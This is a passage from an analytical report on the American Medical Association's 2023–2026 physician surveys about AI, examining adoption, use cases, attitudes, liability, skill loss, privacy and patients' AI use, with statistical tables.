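The average user reports only slightly more use cases than in 2023. If users had stayed at 3.0 use cases each, the increase in users alone would have raised the average per respondent to about 2.2. Growth in the number of users accounts for almost nine-tenths of the rise in that average, and more use cases per user account for the rest. Because the reported averages are rounded, the number per user could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.1 in 2023 and from 3.1 to 3.3 in 2026, so it rose by at most about a fifth. The AMA also added two use cases to its list in 2026, which may have raised that year's figure a little.

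Users have changed which tasks they use AI for more than how many. The seven use cases in the first table received 68 ticks per 100 physicians in 2023 and 179 in 2026. All the others together received 46 in 2023. The 2026 average of 2.3 use cases per physician implies 230 ticks per 100 physicians, which leaves about 51 for the others, even though there were now ten of them instead of eight. Combined use of AI for these other tasks, such as surgical simulation, analysis of data from wearable devices and prediction of staffing needs, has therefore barely grown. The average number of ticks per user rose from 1.8 to 2.5 for the seven published use cases and fell from 1.2 to about 0.7 for the others.

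The AMA probably published the seven most common uses of 2026. If so, the contrast between those and the rest is somewhat exaggerated, because selecting uses by their 2026 results favours the ones that grew. The total for the remaining uses would still be flat. Those uses include automating insurance pre-authorisation, the approval that insurers require before they pay for some treatments. Physicians in 2023 ranked this use second for both relevance and enthusiasm, but it is missing from the published list for 2026.

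The average per user can also stay nearly flat while long-standing users do more, if newcomers have fewer uses. If the 38% who already used AI in 2023 had gone from three use cases to four, the newcomers would need only about 2.3 each to produce the 2026 result. It would be normal for experienced users to add tools and for newcomers to start with one or two. The average also doesn't show differences between other groups, such as employed physicians and those in private practice.

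### What physicians expected and what happened

The AMA also asks physicians when they expect to start using each tool, and their answers in August 2023 were far too optimistic. For each of the seven uses in the table, between 27% and 37% expected to start immediately or within a year, but use rose by only 1 to 8 points over the next 15 months. The gap was largest for draft replies to portal messages, where 37% expected to start within a year and use rose by 4 points.

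The AMA reports these expectations as percentages of all 1,081 respondents. Even if only physicians who considered a tool relevant had answered, the expected growth would be more than twice the actual growth for all seven.

Expectations from November 2024 did better for one tool. The AMA's February 2025 report gives the share of physicians who called each tool relevant and the share who were already using it or expected to within a year. Multiplying the two gives a rough forecast for all physicians:

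| Use case | Rough forecast from the 2024 answers | Use in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of billing codes, charts and visit notes | about 44% | 28% |
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | about 36% | 39% |

This calculation is approximate because the percentages have different bases. For example, the forecast would be too low if some physicians who gave a tool a middling relevance score also planned to use it. The surveys were also slightly more than a year apart, so physicians had more time than the year in which they planned to start using the tools. Even so, use for documentation was well below the forecast, while use for research summaries was slightly above it.

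That difference again suggests that physicians can predict their own behaviour better than their employer's. Someone who plans to try a free research tool can do so the same day, but someone who plans to use an AI scribe may have to wait for others to set a budget, agree a contract and schedule the installation. The AMA did not ask why plans had failed, so this is an inference.

For 2026 the AMA published a new set of expectations. It asked only physicians who had rated a tool's relevance at 3 or more out of 5, and it combined those already using the tool with those who expected to start within the year:

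| Use case | Using, or expecting to use by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 70% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 65% |
| Chart summaries | 64% |
| Documentation of billing codes, charts and visit notes | 61% |
| Translation | 57% |
| Draft replies to patient portal messages | 50% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 45% |
| Automation of insurance pre-authorisation | 43% |
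| Prediction of health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes | 41% |
| Health recommendations and self-care tools for patients | 40% |

These shares leave out physicians who saw little relevance in a tool, so they are not forecasts for the whole profession. The 2026 report doesn't give the relevance scores needed to convert them to shares of all physicians. In 2023, 83% rated the relevance of research summaries at 3 or more, and 86% did so for documentation. If those scores had not changed, the 2026 figures would imply that about 58% of all physicians would use AI for research summaries and 52% for documentation. Documentation use would have to almost double within a year, after gaining 7 points in the previous 14 months. Only the next survey can test these expectations, but the record so far is a reason to discount them for any tool that an employer has to buy.

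### Chatbots at work and at home

In 2023, 22% of physicians used ChatGPT or a similar product at work, 17% occasionally and 5% often. Another 6% had tried one but did not intend to use it again. In 2026, 77% said they used an AI system for personal purposes at least once a week, including 35% who used one every day.

The 22% figure from 2023 and the 77% figure from 2026 come from questions that differ in almost every respect. The 2023 question was about work and covered only chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard. The 2026 question was about life outside work and also covered AI-assisted internet search, customer service chatbots and image generators. A physician who reads the AI answer above search results every week would count toward the 2026 figure, but could truthfully have answered no to the 2023 question. The answer options also differ, since "occasionally" might mean less than once a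 week.

The AMA's 2023 question on personal use of the same chatbots, to which 32% answered "often" or "occasionally", is a fairer starting point because both figures then cover personal use. The comparison still can't separate growth in chatbot use from the effect of the wider definition, so no consistent series supports the AMA's 2026 remark that professional adoption mirrors physicians' "expanded personal use".

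## How enthusiasm and concern moved

Physicians' opinion of AI improved between 2023 and 2026, but their use of it grew much more. The share who see an advantage for patient care rose by 11 points and the share who are more excited than concerned rose by 7, while explicit use rose by 34.

In all three surveys, the AMA asked physicians two general questions about their attitudes toward AI. The first was how much of an advantage AI tools give them in caring for patients, with five answers from "definite advantage" to "definite disadvantage". The second was how "the potential increased use of AI in your professional life" made them feel.

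| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite or some advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | about 23% |

The AMA did not print the last figure for 2026. It is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from 100%.

The excitement question measures the balance between excitement and concern, so a physician who became much more excited and much more worried would still answer "equally". The share giving that answer held steady at 40%, but some physicians may have moved from concern to balance while others moved from balance to excitement.

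Physicians' answers to the advantage question probably rest on more experience now than in 2023. That year, 65% saw an advantage but only 38% named an AI application they used, so at least 27% saw an advantage without reporting any use. By 2026 that minimum had fallen to about 4%. In the press release on the 2023 survey, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, said that nearly two-thirds of physicians saw an advantage "if key requirements are met", a condition that was not in the question.

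### Which changes are larger than sampling error

With the formula for the margin of error given earlier, the changes come out as follows:

| Change in percentage points | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2026 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an advantage | +4 (±3.9) | +7 (±3.3) | +11 (±3.5) |
| More excited than concerned | +5 (±3.9) | +2 (±3.6) | +7 (±3.6) |
| More concerned than excited | −4 (±3.7) | −2 (±3.2) | −6 (±3.4) |

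All three changes from 2023 to 2026 are larger than their margins of error. The changes from 2023 to 2024 are borderline, since rounding alone can shift them by up to a point. The 2-point rise in excitement since 2024 is well within the margin of error, so there may have been no real change.

Excitement rose by 5 points and then by 2, but the difference between those changes has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so it is unclear from the surveys whether growth slowed. There is better evidence that physicians came to see a larger advantage during 2024. The share who chose "definite advantage" rose from 22% to 28%, a clearer change than the rise in the combined figure, while the share who chose "some advantage" fell from 43% to 40%. The AMA's 2026 report does not separate the two answers.

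The partial responses in the 2026 results affect these comparisons too. About 350 physicians gave an opinion on AI but didn't answer the question on adoption. If they were less enthusiastic about AI than the other respondents, they lowered the 2026 results. For example, if 30% of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 39% of the others, the total would be the reported 37%, but the rise since 2023 among physicians who answered both questions would be 9 points instead of 7.

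AMA publications also differ slightly on the earlier figures. The share of physicians who saw an advantage in 2024 is 68% in the AMA's press release and in *Opportunities & Tensions*, a set of AMA slides (Lozovatsky, 2025), but 69% in the 2026 report. Rounding can explain the difference, because the 28% who saw a definite advantage and the 40% who saw some advantage could add up to anything from 67% to 69% before rounding.

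For 2023 the AMA has given both 65% and 63%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the original report's 22% and 43% add up to at least 64% even before they are rounded, so 65% is the figure to use. Starting from 63% would make a borderline rise in 2024 look statistically clear. The AMA's 2024 figures also vary by a point for excitement (35% or 36%) and for the share expecting AI to help with work efficiency (75% or 76%), but this doesn't affect the trend.

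### What physicians expect AI to help or harm

The AMA also asks physicians how they expect AI to affect particular parts of their work. In 2023 and 2024 it published results for 20 factors, and in 2026 it showed ten. The shares expecting AI to be somewhat or very helpful moved unevenly:

| Factor | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work efficiency | 69% | 76% | 78% |
| Diagnostic ability | 72% | 72% | 74% |
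| Cognitive overload | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Stress and burnout | 44% | 54% | not given |
| Patient–physician relationship | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Patient privacy | 15% | 15% | 13% |

Lozovatsky reported a significant increase for nine of the 20 factors between 2023 and 2024. Nine factors rose by at least 4 points, including revenue, operating costs and the capacity to see patients. Five did not change, including diagnostic ability and patient safety. Between those two surveys, physicians' hopes grew more for running a practice than for the quality of medical decisions. Expectations for diagnosis were already high in 2023, and the 2-point rise since then is within sampling error.

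The largest change in the series was in expectations about cognitive overload, the strain of keeping track of too much information and too many tasks. The share of physicians expecting AI to help with it rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, four times the margin of error. Over the same period, use of AI for research summaries tripled and use for chart summaries more than doubled. Both tools reduce how much a physician has to read, so experience with them may explain the rise in optimism, though the AMA has not published expectations separately for users of each tool.

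Trials of AI scribes give this expectation some support. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* covers 13 studies of these tools, two of them randomised trials. In one of the trials, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties either used one of two scribes or worked as usual. Both groups of scribe users reported a significantly lower task load. The reviewers considered the evidence limited, partly because two commercial products dominate it.

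The AMA has not published a complete series of results on burnout. The share of physicians expecting AI to help with burnout rose from 44% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, but for 2026 the AMA gives only the share expecting harm. That share fell from 25% in 2023 to 13% in 2026, a drop far larger than sampling error. In its press release on the 2026 survey, the AMA also reports that 70% see AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. This figure comes from a new question with a list of possible effects, so it does not continue the series from 44% and 54%.

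Research on whether AI scribes reduce burnout is mixed. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study at several medical centres, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the novelty of the tool. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout in a single medical group. Computer records there showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most participants reported saving hours each week on records work outside clinic time. The two measures cover different work and different groups of users, but the contrast is a reason for caution about benefits that physicians report themselves.

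The share of physicians who expected AI to help the patient–physician relationship rose from 34% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, then fell to 38% in 2026. The 6-point fall exceeds its margin of error of 3.7 points. In 2023 more physicians expected harm (39%) than help. The 2026 report notes that the balance is still positive, since 34% expected harm, but does not mention the fall in the share expecting help. The AMA offers no explanation. Patients' own use of chatbots might have contributed by creating a new source of friction with some physicians, but that is speculation.

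Physicians' views on privacy have hardly changed, even though many more physicians now use AI. In both 2023 and 2026, 41% expected AI to harm privacy, and the share expecting it to help never exceeded 15%. The AMA calls privacy the only area where more physicians expect harm than help, but this holds only for the ten factors on its 2026 chart. One factor missing from the chart is health equity, the fair distribution of care and good health between groups of patients. It was the only one of the 20 factors for which the share expecting help fell in 2024, from 35% to 33%, though a fall that small could be chance. The AMA's methodology lists equity among the subjects of the 2026 questionnaire, but the report gives no result for it.

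### Why excitement rose less than use

Excitement would have risen as much as use only if nearly every new user had also become more excited than concerned. A modest difference in excitement between users and non-users is enough to roughly reproduce the published figures. If 43% of users and 22% of non-users had been more excited than concerned in both 2023 and 2026, the growth in explicit use from 38% to 72% would have raised the overall share from 30% to 37%. The same rates would give 32% for 2024, when the reported share was 35%.

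The AMA has not published excitement separately for users and non-users, but its totals can be used to calculate the minimum share of users who were not mainly excited about AI. In 2026, 72% of physicians used AI and 37% were more excited than concerned. Even if every excited physician was a user, at least 35% of physicians used AI without being mainly excited about it. That minimum is almost half of all users, compared with about a fifth in 2023. The calculation assumes that physicians who skipped the adoption question used AI at the same rate as the others. If none of them used AI, the 2026 minimum would be about a third.

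Later in 2026, Doximity found a similar mixture of heavy use and concern. More than half of the physicians it surveyed used AI daily, but worries about accuracy and the effect on trainees remained (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

The spread of AI to physicians who were less keen on new technology probably explains part of this. In 2023 the AMA divided its respondents into "tech adopters", the 49% who said they took up new technology before most of their peers, and the "tech averse", most of whom said they adopted it when their peers did. Among the adopters, 76% saw an advantage in AI, compared with 55% of the others. Adopters could have made up all of the 38% of physicians who used AI that year, but not all of the 72% who used it in 2026, unless the share of adopters had grown a great deal. If that share was still 49%, at least 23% of physicians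 were AI users from the less eager group, or about a third of all users.

If a physician starts using an AI scribe because colleagues do, without becoming more excited about AI, reported use rises but the excitement figure does not. This would explain a large gap between the two trends even if no one was disappointed by AI.

Another possible reason is that employers choose many of the tools physicians use. In *Ready for health AI?*, Robeznieks (2025) reported Lozovatsky's view that organisations often bring AI tools to the physicians they employ, while physicians in private practice do their own research and may be more committed to what they choose. Physicians also seem to have lost some control over these decisions. According to Lozovatsky's slides, the share with no influence on their practice's technology rose from 20% in 2023 to 29% in 2024.

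However, there is more evidence against this explanation than for it. Lozovatsky also told Robeznieks that most organisations don't impose these tools, because they are expensive and nobody wants to pay for something that goes unused. She said far more clinicians opt in than opt out when given the option. In 2023, 66% of employed physicians and 62% of practice owners saw an advantage in AI, a difference within sampling error. Nearly all the net growth in explicit use is among physicians who use research summaries, and the best-known tool for these is free and needs no employer's approval. Some reluctant use of scribes and chart summaries may still be due to employers.

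Physicians may also find AI useful without finding it exciting. In 2026, 76% saw an advantage for patient care, so at least 39% saw one without being more excited than concerned. When asked about AI's biggest opportunity, 56% in 2023 and 57% in 2024 chose relieving administrative burdens, and no other answer reached 20%.

Many physicians are enthusiastic about using AI for dull work. Documentation drew more enthusiasm than any other use in 2023, at 54%, and in 2026 between 57% and 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation and chart summaries. Enthusiasm for chart summaries rose by at least 15 points from 2023, twice the rise in general excitement. Physicians can say they like a specific tool without considering their worries, but when they answer the general question, they have to weigh their excitement against their concern. Persistent concerns such as privacy could therefore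 limit the rise in general excitement while enthusiasm for particular tools grows.

The wording of the general question may also limit how much enthusiasm physicians report. The question is about a potential increase in AI use, not the tools a physician already has. For someone who used no AI in 2023, an increase might have meant a first AI scribe. A physician who already had a scribe and a research tool by 2026 might have thought of software that makes diagnoses or takes over parts of the job. That physician could be happy with today's tools but uneasy about adding more, and the published answers would not separate this from unease about AI in general.

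Among the US public, AI use has grown without any increase in excitement. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* covers a question similar to the AMA's, about the increased use of AI in daily life. In 2023, 10% of adults were more excited than concerned, compared with 9% in June 2026, and 52% were more concerned than excited in both years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the question changed somewhat. Physicians answered about their professional lives, so the levels are not directly comparable, but their opinion improved while the public's did not.

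The published totals show that lukewarm use is common even as belief in AI's advantages grows, but they don't show how much each of these causes contributes, and several may apply to the same physician. The AMA could test the employer explanation by breaking down the 2026 answers by type of tool and by who chose it. If the explanation is right, users of tools that an employer selected should be less excited. To test the effect of late adoption, the AMA would need to know when each physician began using AI and compare recent users with earlier ones. Testing the effect of the wording would require a new experiment that randomly assigned half the respondents to answer about the AI they already use and the other half about an increase in its use.

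## Conditions for adoption and the worries first measured in 2026

In each survey, the AMA asked physicians to rate a list of conditions by how important they were for adopting an AI tool, on a scale from 1 to 5. The AMA counts ratings of 4 and 5 as "important". In 2023, more than 80% of physicians rated each of the leading conditions important. Those shares have changed little since then, although explicit use has nearly doubled.

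| Condition rated important | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice or hospital and its record-system vendor assure data privacy | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| A trusted entity validates safety and efficacy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Standard malpractice insurance covers the tool | 86% | 83% | not given |
| The physician is not liable for errors of AI models | 87% | 82% | not given |

The differences for privacy are within sampling error. The share of physicians who want validation rose by 6 points between 2024 and 2026, about twice the margin of error, so that increase is probably real. The 2023 figure is less comparable because the AMA later added monitoring over time to the validation condition. The share who want freedom from liability fell by 5 points in 2024, more than the margin of error of about 3 points. In its 2026 report, the AMA names malpractice coverage among the top requirements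 but gives no percentage for it.

The highest-rated condition in 2024 was a designated channel for feedback if problems arise, which the AMA had not listed before. Some 88% of physicians wanted one, and the AMA's *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* calls this the number one issue.

A majority of physicians rated 16 of the 18 conditions important in 2023 and 19 of the 21 in 2026. High ratings are easy to give because physicians don't have to choose between conditions. The two exceptions in both years were recommendations from leaders in the practice or specialty (49%, then 48%) and use by other physicians (46%, then 44%). Physicians may underestimate their colleagues' influence, since 37% said in 2023 that they usually adopt new technology when their peers do.

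Physicians rated the importance of validation and privacy, which the AMA calls "prerequisites", but did not say they would refuse a tool that fell short. In 2026, 72% used AI and 88% called validation important, so at least 60% did both if the two groups of respondents were alike. The AMA did not ask whether these users thought anyone had validated their tools.

Physicians also named more practical obstacles when asked about barriers to digital health tools in general. Lozovatsky reports that 63% named high costs and 51% problems with integration, but only 37% named data privacy and security, and 29% insufficient evidence that the tools work.

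The phrase "trusted entity" does not specify whom physicians trust. In 2023, the AMA asked a smaller group of 378 physicians what evidence they look for before using an AI tool, and each could pick two kinds. Of these physicians, 57% chose peer-reviewed literature, 55% chose American clinical trials, and only 21% chose approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or another certifying body. Among the 422 who answered in 2026, literature was still the most common choice at 50%, followed by trials at 40%.

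### Regulation and liability

Physicians' top regulatory priority seems to have changed between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. According to the February 2025 report on the 2024 survey, the AMA asked physicians to rank five regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, and 47% ranked stronger oversight of AI-enabled medical devices first. In 2026, the most common first choice was clear liability frameworks, at 31%.

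Liability was not among the five options in 2024, so a physician who cared most about it had to put something else first. The AMA added liability in 2026, along with post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm after a product is on sale.

The switch could have happened without anyone changing their mind. If 31% would also have put liability first in 2024, had it been an option, and it had drawn the same share of supporters from each of the five other actions, device oversight would have dropped from 47% to about 32%. Post-market surveillance, itself a form of oversight, would have drawn away some of those physicians too, and liability would probably have ranked first.

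The average ranks from 2026 also show no sign of a change, with device oversight still leading the options carried over from 2024. It averaged 3.6, where 1 is most important, behind only the two new options, liability (3.0) and post-market surveillance (3.4). The older options that ranked below it were oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices, and rules on insurers' use of AI, patient consent and disclosure to patients. The AMA could make a proper comparison by removing the two new options from each physician's 2026 ranking and recounting first choices.

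Liability mattered to physicians well before it appeared in the ranking. In 2023 it tied with privacy as the most important condition for adoption.

Physicians fear being blamed for harm involving AI tools. If an AI summary of a patient's chart omits a drug allergy and the physician prescribes the drug, the harmed patient may sue the physician. The developer may argue that a professional should have checked the summary, and the hospital may argue that the physician chose to rely on it. A physician can also face blame for overriding a tool's correct warning. In Healio's *Physician enthusiasm for AI on the rise* (2025), former AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld warned that flawed tools could give wrong recommendations and create new liability concerns.

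Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that, as of August, the question of who would be liable for AI errors remained largely unaddressed.

Checking an AI's output is an imperfect defence against its errors. Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on physicians' diagnostic performance with AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, even physicians trained in AI literacy followed erroneous advice. A rule that makes the physician the final safeguard would therefore hold physicians responsible for errors they often miss.

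The AMA's options on liability would address this fear in different ways. Malpractice cover pays the claim but leaves the physician responsible. Freedom from liability moves the responsibility to someone else, such as the developer or hospital. A "clear framework" could do either, and could even hold the physician responsible in every case, so the 31% who ranked it first were not necessarily asking for protection, although most of them presumably want some.

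### The wish for a say

Physicians have consistently wanted a part in decisions about AI, but fewer now want to make those decisions themselves:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to be responsible for adoption | 36% | 31% | 30% |
| Want to be consulted | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| Have most of the influence over technology decisions, or share it | 48% | 35% | not given |
| Have no influence | 20% | 29% | not given |

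The first two rows add up to 86%, 83% and 85%, so the overall wish for involvement barely changed. But the proportion who actually had most of the influence or an equal share fell by 13 points in 15 months, and the proportion with none rose by 9 points, both well beyond sampling error. Practice owners made up 28% of the sample in 2023 and 26% in 2024, too small a change to explain the loss of influence. The 2026 questionnaire covered influence again, but the AMA's report has no result for it.

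In 2024, 74% of physicians said it was extremely or very important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools. When asked how this should work, 43% preferred a right to opt out of tools that are on by default, 30% preferred to make a one-time choice about whether to use AI, and 19% only wanted to know when AI was in use.

Such a right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a tool contains AI. In 2024, only 58% of physicians were certain whether they used AI for clinical work, and 46% were certain about administrative work.

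### Loss of skills

In 2026 the AMA asked physicians for the first time how concerned they were that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Physicians rated their concern separately for current medical students and residents, for their colleagues and for themselves, from 1 ("not at all concerned") to 5 ("very concerned"). The middle column below is the remainder after subtracting the published shares.

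| Loss of skills in | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students and residents | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Colleagues | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Oneself | 49% | 23% | 28% |

The AMA's headline figure, that 88% of physicians are "very, somewhat, or mildly concerned" about skill loss, doesn't match any row of the table. It probably counts everyone who answered 3 or higher for at least one of the three groups. For trainees alone, 85% did so, and a few physicians who worry only about colleagues or themselves could bring the total to 88%. "Mildly" can't include an answer of 2, because 92% answered 2 or higher for trainees.

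The headline figure therefore depends on whether the middle answer counts. At least 70% of physicians answered 4 or 5 for at least one group, but the published totals don't show the exact share. Excluding the middle answer lowers the share for physicians' own skills from 51% to 28%.

The AMA was inconsistent about this qualification. Its press release, the main announcement of the results, omits "mildly" and reports that 88% "are concerned". Its news article uses the more accurate "at least some concern". Neither makes clear that most of the concern is about other people.

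Physicians early in their careers worry more about their own skills. Among those with less than 10 years in practice, 35% rated this concern at 4 or 5, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. The AMA doesn't give the size of these groups, but a 14-point difference exceeds sampling error if each has at least 80 people, which is likely in a sample of 1,163. The figure was 34% in primary care, 25% in medical specialties and 24% in surgical specialties. The gaps between primary care and the other two groups are only just larger than their margins of error, if the mix of specialties was the same as in the full sample.

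There are two plausible reasons why physicians worry so much more about trainees than about themselves. People tend to think others are more easily led astray than they are. But trainees also face a different risk, because they may never learn a skill if AI does the work for them. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, called this "never-skilling" in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025). Early-career physicians worry more about their own skills than other physicians do, which fits the second explanation.

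Another US survey from June 2026 found far more personal worry. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of the physicians surveyed feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. In the AMA survey, a similar 79% gave an answer other than "not at all concerned" for themselves, so much of the difference from the AMA's 28% may come from how worried physicians had to be to be counted.

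### Whether AI assistance erodes skill

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

In a study published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed endoscopists at four Polish clinics who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, when they had AI on some days but not others, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

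The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study had only 19 endoscopists and no comparison group that went without AI throughout. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further criticisms: the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and neither adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The heavier workload could itself have made the endoscopists less thorough.

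A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work first without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
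|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it, but neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. The inexperienced group seemed to keep some of the gain, but most of that disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists. Of the 13 endoscopists, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

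Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the tool. That would reassure physicians who give up AI more than those who use it regularly and have to manage when it fails.

The Norwegian trial also can't exclude a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for experienced endoscopists runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise. The result for inexperienced endoscopists is even less certain, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial's measure also differs from the Polish one because it depends on the endoscopist's own estimate of a polyp's size.

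In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which AI was also in use. Endoscopists could have improved for other reasons in that time, which might hide a loss of skill. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), drew a less favourable conclusion from the same data. Endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI, and the letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Such distraction during AI use can occur without any loss of skill.

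There is less evidence about trainees, the group physicians worry about most. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better in independent work than those who had trained conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six people, so individual talent could explain the difference. In a randomised trial outside medicine, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then tested what they had learned. The AI group did worse, averaging 50% compared with 67% for the others, Scientific American reports.

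Sánchez calls the evidence of skill loss a "signal", the review's term for a finding that comes from a single study or from a design that can't rule out other explanations. The review's nine main studies include the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial, whose results weaken the signal further.

It is also unclear how far the colonoscopy findings apply to the ways most physicians use AI. Detecting a growth on a screen is a visual skill, whereas physicians most often use AI to look up research. In the AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Youngjin Cho, who teaches medical students in Georgia, worries that students who go straight to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT will not learn to reason for themselves or to find and judge information. The colonoscopy studies don't test those abilities.

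Not every loss of skill is harmful. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the AAMC that he can no longer read a map "and that's fine". But he added that physicians need to keep up their skills because AI is not always available, and pointed to airline pilots, who must pass simulator tests every six months. On this view, a hospital should decide which skills its physicians would need if the software failed.

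### Privacy and the source of the tool

Privacy was the first condition in the AMA's surveys, and the 2026 survey added a question about it that separates tools by who provides them. About 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools that their institution does not provide or sponsor, compared with 42% for institutional tools.

A hospital can negotiate where patient data goes and who may use it, while a physician who signs up alone usually has to accept the company's terms. Most physicians also say an assurance from their own practice and its record-system vendor is important, a condition that an outside tool can't easily meet.

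This doesn't fit well with the pattern of growth, because the use that rose fastest was research summaries, for which physicians can sign up to a free service without their employer. Some may reduce the risk by leaving out anything that identifies a patient, and others may worry but use the tool anyway. The AMA could learn more by comparing the concern of physicians who use outside tools with that of physicians who don't. Even the lower figure of 42% is high for software that an employer has presumably examined.

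### Patients' own use of AI

The other new subject in 2026 was patients' use of AI, and here physicians' views depended on the task. Overall, 70% thought that patients' use of general chatbots for health information or decisions was positive or had no impact. The AMA then asked how much they wanted patients to use AI for nine purposes:

| Patients' use of AI for | Never or rarely want it | Sometimes or definitely want it |
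|---|---|---|
| Medications and their side effects | 17% | 68% |
| General health questions | 15% | 64% |
| Personal questions about their own health | 24% | 55% |
| Reviewing the note from their last visit | 22% | 50% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 37% | 43% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 35% | 40% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 40% | 37% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 46% | 31% |
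| Interpreting pathology results | 49% | 31% |

Physicians were more willing to let patients use AI for laboratory results than for scans or tissue samples. The AMA did not ask why, but one possible reason is that many laboratory values come with a normal range, while a radiology or pathology report needs more context and may contain the first news of a cancer.

The AMA's summary of the report overstated physicians' opposition to patients using AI for radiology or pathology results. It said nearly half would "never" want this, but in the chart only 25% and 26% chose "never". The figures rise to 46% and 49% when "rarely" answers are included. The press release said nearly half "strongly oppose" such use. AuntMinnie repeated that phrase but also gave the correct figures for "never or rarely".

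Physicians suspect that some patients use AI without telling them. Thirty percent believed that most of their patients were probably using it, but only 8% said that most disclosed it, and 29% had never had a patient mention it.

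## What the AMA data show about specialties, settings and career stages

The AMA's surveys can't show which physicians took up AI fastest. The 2026 report describes its respondents by specialty, practice setting and years in practice, but gives adoption only for all of them together. Measuring growth within a group requires adoption figures for at least two years, and the AMA has published adoption by group only once, for employed and private-practice physicians in 2024. It doesn't appear to have published another breakdown since. At the start of December 2026, the web page for the series, *Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, linked only to the March report.

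The AMA's published totals show very little about how AI use differs by specialty, setting or career stage. They are compatible with a 20-point gap between primary care and surgery, in either direction. They are even compatible with the implausible case in which no primary care physician used AI, because 28% of physicians named no use case in 2026 and primary care physicians made up 25% of respondents. The AMA could calculate AI use for each group, since it asked respondents for their age, specialty, practice type, ownership status and years in practice. Doximity already publishes estimates by specialty for literature search.

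The AMA has published these results by group:

| Wave | Groups compared | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Primary care and specialists; owners and employees; "tech adopters" and "tech averse" | Whether AI gives an advantage in patient care; for primary care and specialists, also the relevance of each use case |
| 2024 | Employed and private practice | Headline adoption figure, seven use cases and a few opinions |
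| 2026 | Practice settings and age groups | Whether physicians had received any AI training |
| 2026 | Career stages and specialties | Concern about losing one's own skills |

No result appears for the same groups in two waves, so there is no trend by group for opinions either.

### Opinions and interest in 2023

Specialty and ownership made little difference to physicians' general opinion of AI in the first survey. The AMA reported these answers on whether AI tools give an advantage in caring for patients:

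| Group | Respondents | Advantage | Neither | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 420 | 66% | 25% | 10% |
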